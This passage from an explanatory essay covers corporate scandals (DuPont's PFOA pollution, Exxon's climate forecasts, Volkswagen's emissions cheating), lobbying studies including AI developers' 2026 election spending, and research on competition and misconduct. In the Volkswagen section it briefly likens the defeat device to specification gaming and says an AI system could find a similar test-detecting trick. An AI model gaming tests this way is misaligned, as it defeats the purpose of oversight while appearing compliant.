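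The study is strong evidence that somebody traded on secret information and that the companies had a lot to gain. It can't show that the companies caused the coups, as Dube and colleagues acknowledge, because United Fruit's shares would have risen just as much if the CIA had cared only about communism. The sample includes only governments that had seized company property, so the study can't show whether seizing property made a coup more likely.

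### DuPont and PFOA

From 1951 to 2013, the American company DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, a non-stick plastic, at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. Other companies made similar plastics, but the Teflon brand gave DuPont considerable power over prices.

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents from lawsuits to reconstruct what DuPont knew about the chemical PFOA. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981, the company monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with PFOA while pregnant. Two of the babies had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but did not warn the authorities or the plant's neighbours. In 1984, its employees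 quietly collected tap water nearby and found PFOA in it.

DuPont's business heads met that May to choose between giving up PFOA, incinerating the waste, and carrying on as before. The medical and legal departments wanted to give up PFOA. The executives worried about losing $100–200 million a year in profit, so they carried on without the incinerator and later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales ask whether this choice was good for shareholders. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Future costs count for less than present ones, so at their discount rate of 5.6%, running it forever is equivalent to paying $1 million/0.056, or about $17.9 million, today. Adding the construction cost gives a total of about $18.9 million.

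DuPont eventually paid far more than that in penalties and settlements, but much later. They discount these payments at 9.8% a year. The largest was a settlement of about $670 million in 2017, 33 years after the meeting, and its value in 1984 was only

$670 million / 1.098³³ ≈ $31 million.

Earlier payments, mostly from a class action settled in the mid-2000s, bring the total to about $100 million in 1984 money. If p is the chance of being caught, the incinerator pays for itself only if

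p × $100 million > $18.8 million,

so p must be above about 19%. Below that, a manager who cared only about shareholders would pollute.

DuPont's pollution is a real-world version of the tannery example, in which a firm saves £8 by doing £30 of damage. Shapira and Zingales estimate the health costs at $369 million in 1984 dollars, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people with the highest exposure. DuPont could have prevented much of this harm for about a twentieth of that amount.

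They argue that the chance of being caught probably looked smaller than 19%. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered companies a partial amnesty for risks they had failed to report. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Catching DuPont also depended on four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took up the case of a local farming family whose cattle had died. DuPont's lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just started to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers who sued DuPont spent part of a settlement on an unusually large health study, which led to the much larger payment in 2017. If each event had an independent chance of 50%, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

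That last calculation gives only the chance that DuPont would get caught in this particular way, but a journalist, a whistleblower or another lawyer might have exposed DuPont instead. The 19% threshold also leaves out damage to the company's reputation. If DuPont had expected to lose another $100 million in future business, the threshold would have halved. On the other hand, an incinerator could not have removed the PFOA already in the water, so it would not have prevented all the lawsuits.

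We also do not know whether anyone at DuPont did this calculation. A memo about the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard, though the memo left out important evidence. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents do not clearly show a conscious decision to harm people, but the documents do show that the company avoided learning more. In 1991 its executives refused to fund a health study that its scientists had asked for, preferring to "do the study after we are sued".

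DuPont also used political influence to protect itself. It helped shape a 1976 law that allowed chemicals already in use to stay on the market unless regulators had evidence of a substantial risk. That evidence usually had to come from the companies. When the EPA later took an interest in PFOA, DuPont hired two former senior EPA officials.

Pressure from rivals doesn't explain DuPont's decision against the incinerator, which would have cost less than 2% of the $1.1 billion in future profits that the company expected from PFOA. In Shleifer's account, protesters can shame a company with a valuable brand into behaving better. DuPont had such a brand, but the public hadn't heard of PFOA and so couldn't protest about it.

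### ExxonMobil's climate forecasts

Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, was one of the world's largest oil companies, but it had many competitors, including state-owned producers. Its scientists began warning managers about global warming in the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked how accurate the company's forecasts were.

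The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature forecasts from between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the rest from outside research. A forecast passed if its warming trend matched the observed trend within the margin of uncertainty. Ten of the 16 passed (63%), or ten of 12 (83%) if forecasts from the same graph count as one. The average forecast was for warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in forecasts by academic and government scientists.

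Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its error with the error from assuming no warming. If that assumption is wrong by 0.4°C on average and a forecast is wrong by 0.1°C, the forecast scores 75%. The company's own models averaged 72% to 75%, depending on whether the test allowed for differences between expected and actual greenhouse gas levels. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the test without that allowance.

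The company's leaders described the science very differently. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said the models were too poor to predict the effect of carbon dioxide reaching 600 parts per million instead of 450. A 1982 Exxon forecast had put the difference at 1.3°C of warming. Exxon's scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, which was roughly correct.

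Five of the twelve documents containing the company's forecasts were published scientific papers, so the contrast is mainly between its science and its public relations. The forecasts' accuracy became clear only later, but the margins of error given by the company's scientists had always excluded zero human-caused warming. Two of the three researchers who analysed the documents had given expert help to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check their choice of quotations, although anyone can compare the forecasts with the temperature record.

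Climate change harms people all over the world and will harm many who are not yet born. Journalists published Exxon's internal documents in 2015, and dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies. Nobody knows how much sooner governments would have acted if Exxon had told the public what its scientists told managers.

Competition did not make other firms more honest. Supran and colleagues cite evidence that the American oil industry's trade association knew about the risk of global warming by the 1950s, the coal industry by the 1960s, and Ford, General Motors and the French oil company Total by the 1970s. Oil companies compete for customers, but restrictions on fossil fuels would threaten them all, so no rival had a commercial reason to expose Exxon.

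### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen faced strong competition, especially in the United States, where it sold far fewer cars than Toyota or General Motors. It wanted to become the world's largest carmaker and hoped that "clean diesel" cars would attract Americans who might otherwise buy Toyota's hybrids. It pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017 and admitted that supervisors had realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well. These gases damage lungs and help form smog.

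Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the car's speed, the engine's running time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. During the test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Depending on the model, turning the controls down saved fuel, reduced wear on the exhaust filter or let drivers go longer without refilling the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

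Regulators wanted clean air, but they measured emissions in a laboratory because that was easier to standardise. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and fully applied the emissions controls only then. AI researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a measure while defeating its purpose. Volkswagen's engineers knew what the test was for and that the law banned such software, so this was deliberate fraud, whereas an AI system could find a similar trick by trial and error.

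Outsiders exposed the software by measuring the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to run the tests with portable instruments on board, and the results were published in 2014. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A team from MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution from the American cars alone would cause about 59 early deaths.

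Volkswagen's shareholders suffered too. The company lost about a third of its market value within days, and the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion. The company's conduct was therefore misaligned both directly and socially in the end, although managers who expected never to be caught may have thought they were serving the owners.

Competition helps explain why Volkswagen wanted a cheap, attractive diesel car. Other carmakers also sold diesels that were much dirtier on the road than in laboratory tests, as we would expect if rivals copy harmful practices that save money. But in 2021 the European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had illegally agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. The companies still competed on price and performance, and more competition over clean exhausts might have reduced the harm.

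### Comparing the four scandals

| Company | Market position | Main conduct | Who bore the cost | What exposed or checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Fruit | Dominant in Guatemala and in American banana sales | Lobbied for action against a government | Guatemalans | An antitrust suit, after the coup |
| DuPont | Strong brand, some rivals | Hid pollution and weakened regulation | Neighbours and workers | A farming family's lawsuit |
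| ExxonMobil | Very large, with many rivals | Cast doubt on climate science | People harmed by climate change | Journalists, then lawsuits |
| Volkswagen | Strong rivals | Cheated an emissions test | People who breathed the exhaust, and later shareholders | Tests on the road |

Market power may not explain the differences between these cases. United Fruit had the most market power and the closest link to force, while the company with the strongest rivals cut a cost that those rivals also faced. But United Fruit also had land that a government could seize, and it operated during the Cold War. A competitive banana company with the same land might have lobbied just as hard. The way these cases became famous is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions from them.

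Suppose an economy has 100 dominant firms and 1,000 small competitive ones, and that 20 of the dominant firms and 400 of the small ones hide some serious harm. Dominant firms attract journalists and have enough money to be worth suing, so half of the guilty ones get caught, compared with only 1% of the guilty small firms. A book of the exposed cases would contain ten dominant firms and four small ones. Readers would probably blame monopoly, even though the small competitive firms were twice as likely to hide harm.

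The bias could also run the other way, because a dominant company may be better at hiding evidence or persuading regulators to look elsewhere, while rivals may expose each other. We would need to know how many firms of each kind misbehaved without getting caught, and a collection of scandals leaves those firms out. Shapira and Zingales make no claim about how common such behaviour is. They chose DuPont because its good reputation made it an unlikely offender, and their case helps explain how lawsuits, regulators and reputation can all fail at once.

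Such records also leave out most of what corporations do well. DuPont's products were useful, ExxonMobil's fuel heated homes and moved food, and United Fruit made bananas cheap in cold countries. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that since the Second World War, American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. If that is roughly right, a company's profits greatly understate its benefits to other people, and a history of scandals gives a misleading picture of corporations as a whole.

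These benefits matter when we judge whether corporations have done more good than harm, but they don't excuse harm that companies could have avoided cheaply. DuPont could have installed an incinerator at its plant and kept selling Teflon. ExxonMobil is a harder case, because burning its fuel produces both the benefit and the damage. But the company could have sold the same fuel without misleading the public about the damage.

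## Statistical studies of market concentration and lobbying

American lobbying records are a much less biased source of evidence than famous scandals. Since 1995, federal law has required lobbyists to report who pays them and how much, so economists can compare companies that lobby with the many that don't. Economists still have to separate the effect of weak competition from the effect of size, because growing companies tend to both buy other companies and hire lobbyists.

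### Lobbying after American mergers

Cowgill and colleagues predicted that mergers increase lobbying. They tested this with records of mergers, federal lobbying and donations from corporate political action committees (PACs) for about 15,000 companies, most of them publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017. Corporate PACs collect money from a company's managers and staff and give it to candidates. About 84% of the companies never lobbied in those years. Those that did spent an average of $670,000 a year, though the median was $56,000.

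A merged company will usually spend more on lobbying than either of its parts did, even if their total spending hasn't risen. For example, if a company that spends $300,000 every half-year merges with one that spends $100,000, and the new company spends $400,000, the total is unchanged. Cowgill and colleagues therefore added up the spending of merging companies even for the years before they merged. In this example, only spending above $400,000 would count as an increase.

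Their first method, an event study, compares the change in this combined spending after a merger with the trend at companies that did not merge at that time. It holds combined revenue constant, so sales growth alone should not produce a result. It also accounts for industry trends and each company's habits around elections. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that companies lobbied before a merger to get it approved. Between 2010 and 2019, the American authorities asked for more information about fewer than 4% of the deals reported to them each year, so most companies had no opposition to prepare for.

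An event study can still mistake a hidden cause for an effect of the merger. An ambitious new chief executive, for example, might buy a rival and hire lobbyists in the same year. The second method, a differential-exposure design, uses the fact that mergers come in waves that hit some industries harder than others. It gives each company a score:

predicted mergers = sum over industries of (the company's initial share of revenue from the industry × mergers in that industry so far).

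If telecoms has had 50 mergers and retail 10, a company that started with 80% of its revenue from telecoms and 20% from retail scores 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. A company with the opposite mix scores 18. The first company is more likely to have merged, regardless of who runs it. The method uses only the part of each company's merger history that the score predicts.

This addresses the possibility that an ambitious chief executive drives both mergers and lobbying, but a merger wave can also have causes that affect lobbying. For example, telecoms deregulation may prompt companies to merge and to lobby without either causing the other. Cowgill and colleagues addressed this in the event study by comparing companies in the same industry and the same half-year, and got similar results. A sceptic would therefore need a different alternative explanation for each method's results.

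| Change after an average merger | Event study | Differential-exposure design |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying per half-year | $69,000–74,000 more | $142,000–179,000 more |
| PAC donations per half-year | $3,900–4,500 more | $9,400–11,100 more |
| Chance of having set up an in-house lobbying team | 1.5 percentage points higher | About 7 points higher |

The rise in lobbying equals roughly 15% to 35% of what merging companies spent on average. The second method probably gives larger numbers because it draws more on large companies. The rise in PAC donations is small, and chance could explain it in some versions of the analysis.

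The event study found an increase of about $66,000 per half-year among companies with above-median revenue and about $16,000 among smaller ones, though the smaller increase could be chance. Mergers also had a bigger effect when the companies were in the same line of business. The estimated rise is about $83,000 if the merging companies all belong to one industry and about $50,000 if they span five. Trade associations spent $154,000 to $209,000 more per half-year for each merger among their industry's companies.

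These patterns fit the theory of rent dissipation, in which rivals that stop undercutting each other keep more of the gain from a favourable law. But mergers between companies in different industries also seem to increase lobbying, even though those companies competed little beforehand. Scale may be part of the explanation, since a merged company may find it easier to pay for a Washington office. Cowgill and colleagues also considered whether mergers attract hostile attention from politicians, leading companies to lobby in self-defence, but found no increase in how much managers discussed political risk on calls with investors.

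Comparisons between industries show a weaker link. Cowgill and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, which did not find a strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. Industries also differ in many other ways, such as how much they sell to the government, and these differences could hide an effect of concentration or create a false one. The merger study's focus on changes within companies is therefore an advantage.

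### Alone or through an association

In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) calculated how much of each industry's spending on American trade-policy lobbying from 1999 to 2001 came from individual firms and how much from trade associations. Firms in concentrated industries did more of their lobbying alone than firms in competitive industries, which relied more on associations. This is nearly the opposite of what Olson's collective-action problem suggests, which is that industries with many competitors should struggle to lobby together.

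Their explanation begins with what a firm can gain from a tariff on its own product. The maker of a distinctive toy can raise its price once a tariff shuts out the closest foreign copy. A maker of ordinary steel bolts can't do the same, because customers will switch to another domestic brand, so it needs a tariff on every kind of bolt. An association is the natural way to ask for one. The firms may still contribute too little, as Olson expected, but lobbying alone would help them even less.

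Industries whose products were hardest to substitute did about 4 to 6 percentage points more of their lobbying through individual firms than other industries did. The difference was 18 to 28 points in the underlying tendency, which the statistical model estimates as if shares could go below 0% or above 100%. The estimates differ because many industries lobby almost entirely in one way, so a change in competition often cannot move their share any further.

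This does not contradict the merger study, because Bombardini and Trebbi explain how an industry divides its lobbying, not how much it does in total. But it weakens the argument that competition leaves an industry politically helpless. The earlier *Together or Alone in Lobbying for Trade Policy* (Trebbi and Bombardini, 2008) found that the way firms lobby affects policy even when total spending is the same. Industries that lobbied through associations got more protection from imports.

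### Politicians on the payroll in Italy

A company can also gain influence by employing a politician. Italian local politicians can keep a job at a private firm while they hold office. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) linked records of firms, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014 to identify which firms employed these politicians. In the paper's model, such connections help a firm get through bureaucracy and regulation.

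Political connections were widespread, especially among large firms. Akcigit and colleagues describe a "leadership paradox" in which market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to have connections, but much less likely to innovate. Connected firms were more likely to survive and grew faster in revenue and employment, but not in productivity. Industries with many connected firms were less dynamic overall.

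Successful firms might attract politicians, so the connection might not cause the growth. Akcigit and colleagues therefore looked at local elections that one side barely won. Luck largely decides such elections, so firms with an employee on the winning side should otherwise resemble those with one on the losing side. This comparison confirmed that connections bring growth without higher productivity.

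The Italian results support part of the selection claim, since firms with political connections survived and expanded without getting better at their work. They give less support to the idea that competition drove firms to seek those connections, because the market leaders had the most connections. The lack of innovation resembles the outcome in Callander and colleagues' model, in which a protected leader stops investing. But the model also predicts that the most dominant firms will want less protection, and the Italian leaders do not seem to have lost interest in political connections. Some connections may also have done little harm, for example if they only sped up a permit the firm deserved.

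### Why companies spend so little on politics

Companies spend surprisingly little on political influence, given what it seems to be worth. Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that it persisted. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. By one estimate, $192,000 in donations from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

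That would be a return of about $26,000 for every dollar donated. If donations paid that well, companies should have been eager to donate. But 40% of America's 500 largest companies had no PAC, and the average PAC donation to a candidate was $1,700, far below the legal limit of $10,000.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that campaign donations buy little influence. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress and found that about three-quarters of the estimates showed either no statistically significant effect or the opposite effect to the one donors would want. In their own analysis of the House of Representatives between 1978 and 1994, extra donations had no detectable effect on how often members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, once each member was compared only with their own record at other times. They think most donors give for the same reasons that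 people give to charity. Individuals provided about $2.4 billion of the nearly $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, at an average of $115 each.

One reply is that campaign donations were never the main expense. Bombardini and Trebbi report that lobbying cost more than $2.59 billion in 2006, while campaign contributions for Congress came to $345 million over two years. But $2.59 billion was about 0.1% of federal spending at the time, so counting lobbying only partly resolves the puzzle.

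Votes in Congress also come late in the process, and a company may have used its influence elsewhere, by changing the wording of a bill, keeping it from reaching a vote or persuading a regulator to interpret it generously. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argued in 2013 that an interest group can also influence a politician by threatening to fund an opponent. If the politician gives in, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so no contribution appears in the data.

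In 2010 the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision allowed corporations to spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates, so the small sums spent in 2000 are a poor guide to election spending now. Still, anyone who argues that companies can easily buy the laws they want has to explain why most companies never try.

### AI developers in 2025 and 2026

AI developers compete hard for customers and disagree about how the government should regulate them. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that the two companies and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a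 year earlier.

Older technology companies spend more on lobbying but have increased their spending less. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million a year later (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, such as privacy and online safety.

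Tullock's puzzle also applies to these companies. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The three companies together spent about $1 on lobbying for every $2,300 of Anthropic's revenue.

They and their backers spent far more on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates.

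Two networks of these groups opposed each other. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money did not go towards elections.

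Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the total a little lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

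This resembles the contest for private favours in Cowgill and colleagues' earlier model, where a merger between the two sides would have ended the contest. The fight also shows that a company can seek influence by asking for more regulation. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that some lawmakers suspect Anthropic of using safety concerns to hold back competitors. Spending records cannot show whether they are right, since a company that sincerely feared AI might support the same law as one that wanted to burden its rivals.

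These records also cannot show that competition caused the increase. AI developers were growing quickly, and POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, so even a monopolist would have had reasons to hire more lobbyists. Many of the largest gifts came from individuals, whose political beliefs may matter as much to them as their investments.

Spending by AI super PACs did not reliably win races. Stan reports that they spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats and that most of the Republicans they supported in the closest races lost. Sledge found that, before the general election, only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where spending is unlikely to change the result but may still earn a future legislator's goodwill.

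### What lobbying records leave out

Federal lobbying records cover payments for only certain kinds of work. Under the 1995 law, a person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who occasionally telephones a senator does not count. The records also leave out lobbying of state governments, as well as research grants and advertising that might change what officials and voters think.

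Money that a company sends through a trade association appears under the association's name, and researchers cannot trace it back to the company. Firms in competitive industries use associations more, so a study of individual companies could make these firms look less politically active than they are. Cowgill and colleagues reduced this problem by studying associations separately.

Election spending can be even harder to follow because some groups do not have to name their donors. Sledge also found that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

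More lobbying does not always mean more power, because rivals' efforts can cancel out. In Tullock's contest model, two equal firms each have a 50% chance of winning whether they spend 25 apiece or 1 apiece. A company that officials already favour may spend very little. In that case, ranking companies' power by their lobbying spending would put a struggling challenger above a securely protected rival.

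To measure power, researchers need to know what the spending changed. The Italian study comes closest to showing this, since it compares similar firms after an election gave some of them a connection to someone in office. Cowgill and colleagues show that companies try harder to influence the government after they merge, but do not show which policies the companies lobbied for or whether they got them.

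## Field studies of competition and misconduct

Lobbying records show how hard companies try to gain influence, but contain almost nothing about harm to outsiders. Economists have studied that harm more directly by comparing how often firms break rules or cut corners when they face many rivals versus few. Competition made firms behave worse in some of these studies and better in others.

Most of the results fit the idea that competition makes firms serve whoever chooses the supplier. Firms with more rivals have more reason to behave well if the people who choose suffer from bad conduct and can see it. If the conduct mainly harms others, competition can lead firms to engage in it.

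### Customers who want a rule broken

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars, and private garages do most of them at a price the state sets. Drivers want their cars to pass, but the people who breathe the exhaust would prefer honest tests. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each station and compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

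On average, 93% of cars passed. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, so about one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had roughly three times that effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition let at least 39,000 extra cars pass over the four years. These were a tiny share of the tests, but the dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all car emissions.

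Stations might also cluster where people take better care of their cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that cheating would explain but better-maintained cars would not. City governments, universities and utilities ran 442 stations only for their own vehicles. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

A rule that differed by model year provided further evidence. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before a test, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after a fair amount of driving. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one, which made their passes harder to fake. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.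 The slightly stricter rule seems to have prevented most of the harm from competition without reducing the number of competitors.

Garages had good reason to be lenient because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and repairs bring in far more money than tests. Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points at stations in their first year, compared with 0.07 points at established ones. New stations with no rival nearby were stricter than established ones, so the newcomers were not simply less honest. About 40% of new stations stopped testing within a year, and the fear of closing may have made them more willing to cheat.

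The study's main weakness is that garage owners choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they haven't definitively shown that competition caused the leniency. The effect is also small compared with the likely amount of cheating. Earlier studies of an older type of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. However, a station with no rival within two blocks is not a true monopolist, because drivers can go further, so the comparison may understate the full effect of competition.

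### Ratings that the rated company pays for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors want accurate ratings, but a company that sells bonds wants a high rating so it can borrow more cheaply. The company pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Agencies charged investors instead until the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

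Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the credit rating business. Another agency, Fitch, issued less than 10% of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997, but about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this difference in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to study American ratings from 1995 to 2006, including about 19,600 annual ratings of companies. When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself at other times and accounted for changes in its finances.

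The ratings also became worse at predicting default, which suggests that they had not risen simply because companies were safer. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as "investment grade", the safer category. In industries where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups were equally likely to default. Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries with more competition, so the companies had probably not become harder to judge.

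But Fitch did not choose industries at random, and whatever attracted it to an industry may also have affected ratings there. Becker and Milbourn tried to avoid this problem by predicting Fitch's later shares from its share in 1995. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the same market with this problem in mind. Economists still disagree about whether competition inflates ratings or agencies protect their reputations. The rating results are therefore less secure than the New York results, which include a comparison group with no customers to lose.

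A company cannot escape a harsh rating by refusing to pay for it, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States. Becker and Milbourn think competition encourages flattering ratings mainly by reducing the value of a good reputation. Suppose an agency could earn £8 million now by flattering its clients, but would lose £10 million in future fees when investors stopped trusting it. The agency would do better to stay honest. If a new rival cuts those future fees to £6 million, flattering clients becomes more profitable. This resembles Shleifer's argument that firms with rents are better able to behave ethically. It also means that the harm depends partly on how much future business an agency has to lose, as well as on who chooses the agency.

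Stock analysts recommend which shares to buy, and the investors who use their advice pay them indirectly. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2010 study by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk that found positive effects of competition among analysts. The condition predicts this difference from rating agencies. But faster feedback could explain the result just as well, because investors can soon check analysts' short-term forecasts, while a bond may not fall due for 20 years.

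The evidence from other rating markets is mixed. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies in which rating quality improved after S&P became the second agency to rate them. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government debt from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. The effect of competition may depend on who the new competitor is.

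### Hidden profits

Customers rarely know whether a factory pays all its taxes. A factory that hides some of its profit can charge them less, while other taxpayers bear the cost. The condition therefore predicts more cheating where there is more competition.

Cai and Liu (2009), in *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, tested whether competition leads firms to avoid tax, using data on Chinese industrial firms. Because they couldn't observe true profits, they estimated each firm's profit using national income accounting and compared it with the profit the firm reported. If estimated profit rises by 100 at each of two firms, but reported profit rises by 80 at one and 60 at the other, the second firm is probably hiding more. Cai and Liu found that firms in more competitive industries avoided more tax, and that firms at a disadvantage to their rivals had a stronger incentive to do so. A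 related working paper, Cai, Liu and Xiao's *Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?*, reports the same pattern among more than 20,000 large and medium-sized Chinese firms between 1995 and 2002.

This method relies on the profit estimates being about equally accurate in all industries. If they were less accurate in competitive industries, the errors could be mistaken for hidden profit. Cai and Liu still found the effect in further checks, including tests using policy changes that altered competition for reasons unrelated to any one firm.

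Studies of tax avoidance elsewhere disagree about whether competition increases it. Pittman and Podolski (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Tax Avoidance*, found that a large increase in competition from imports (one standard deviation) cut the share of profit that firms paid in tax by 9%, for example from 30% to a little over 27%. The link was strongest among firms that were short of money or had other particular reasons or opportunities to save tax. But *The relation between product market competition and corporate tax avoidance* found that firms in Korea avoided less tax where competition was stronger, and attributed this to competition disciplining managers.

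Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Two Faces of Product Market Competition and Tax Avoidance*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They argue that competition makes managers more eager to avoid tax by increasing the threat of punishment for poor results, but also reduces profits, so shareholders have less tax to save. With a 25% tax rate, a firm that hides a profit of £100 million saves £25 million, while one that hides £20 million saves £5 million. They found that avoidance first rises and then falls as competition increases. Chinese and Korean industries could lie on different sides of the peak, though none of these studies tested that. The condition explains why competition gives customers no reason to stop tax avoidance, but it can't be used to predict how much avoidance there will be.

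### Hospital patients and car buyers

Hospitals provide the clearest evidence that competition can improve conduct. Patients who choose a bad hospital bear the harm themselves, and may die there. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2015) scored the management of about 100 public hospitals in England from staff interviews, then compared hospitals that had more or fewer rivals nearby.

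Bloom and colleagues studied hospital competition using the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals in areas where they expect a close election. Such areas therefore have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well those hospitals are run. Simply counting rivals could mislead, because the government might keep more hospitals open in places with sicker or richer residents. An extra rival improved a hospital's management score by about 0.4 standard deviations, and more patients survived heart attacks. These estimates could still be wrong if governments also helped hospitals in these areas in other ways, such as by giving them extra money.

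Competition affected hospitals and New York's garages differently, even though the government set the prices in both cases and suppliers had to compete on quality. The difference was that patients wanted good treatment, while owners of polluting cars wanted a lenient test. This explanation fits heart attack patients less well, since they usually go wherever the ambulance takes them. They may have benefited because hospitals that improved their management to attract other patients got better at all kinds of care.

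Competition between hospitals can also hurt patients other than those choosing between them. Bennett and colleagues describe a 2010 study of American liver transplant centres by their co-author Jason Snyder. Centres that faced competition put patients in intensive care unnecessarily, to make them seem sicker and move them up the waiting list. This favoured a centre's own patients over other people who needed a liver. In practice it had little effect on anyone's health, because rival centres did the same and their efforts mostly cancelled out.

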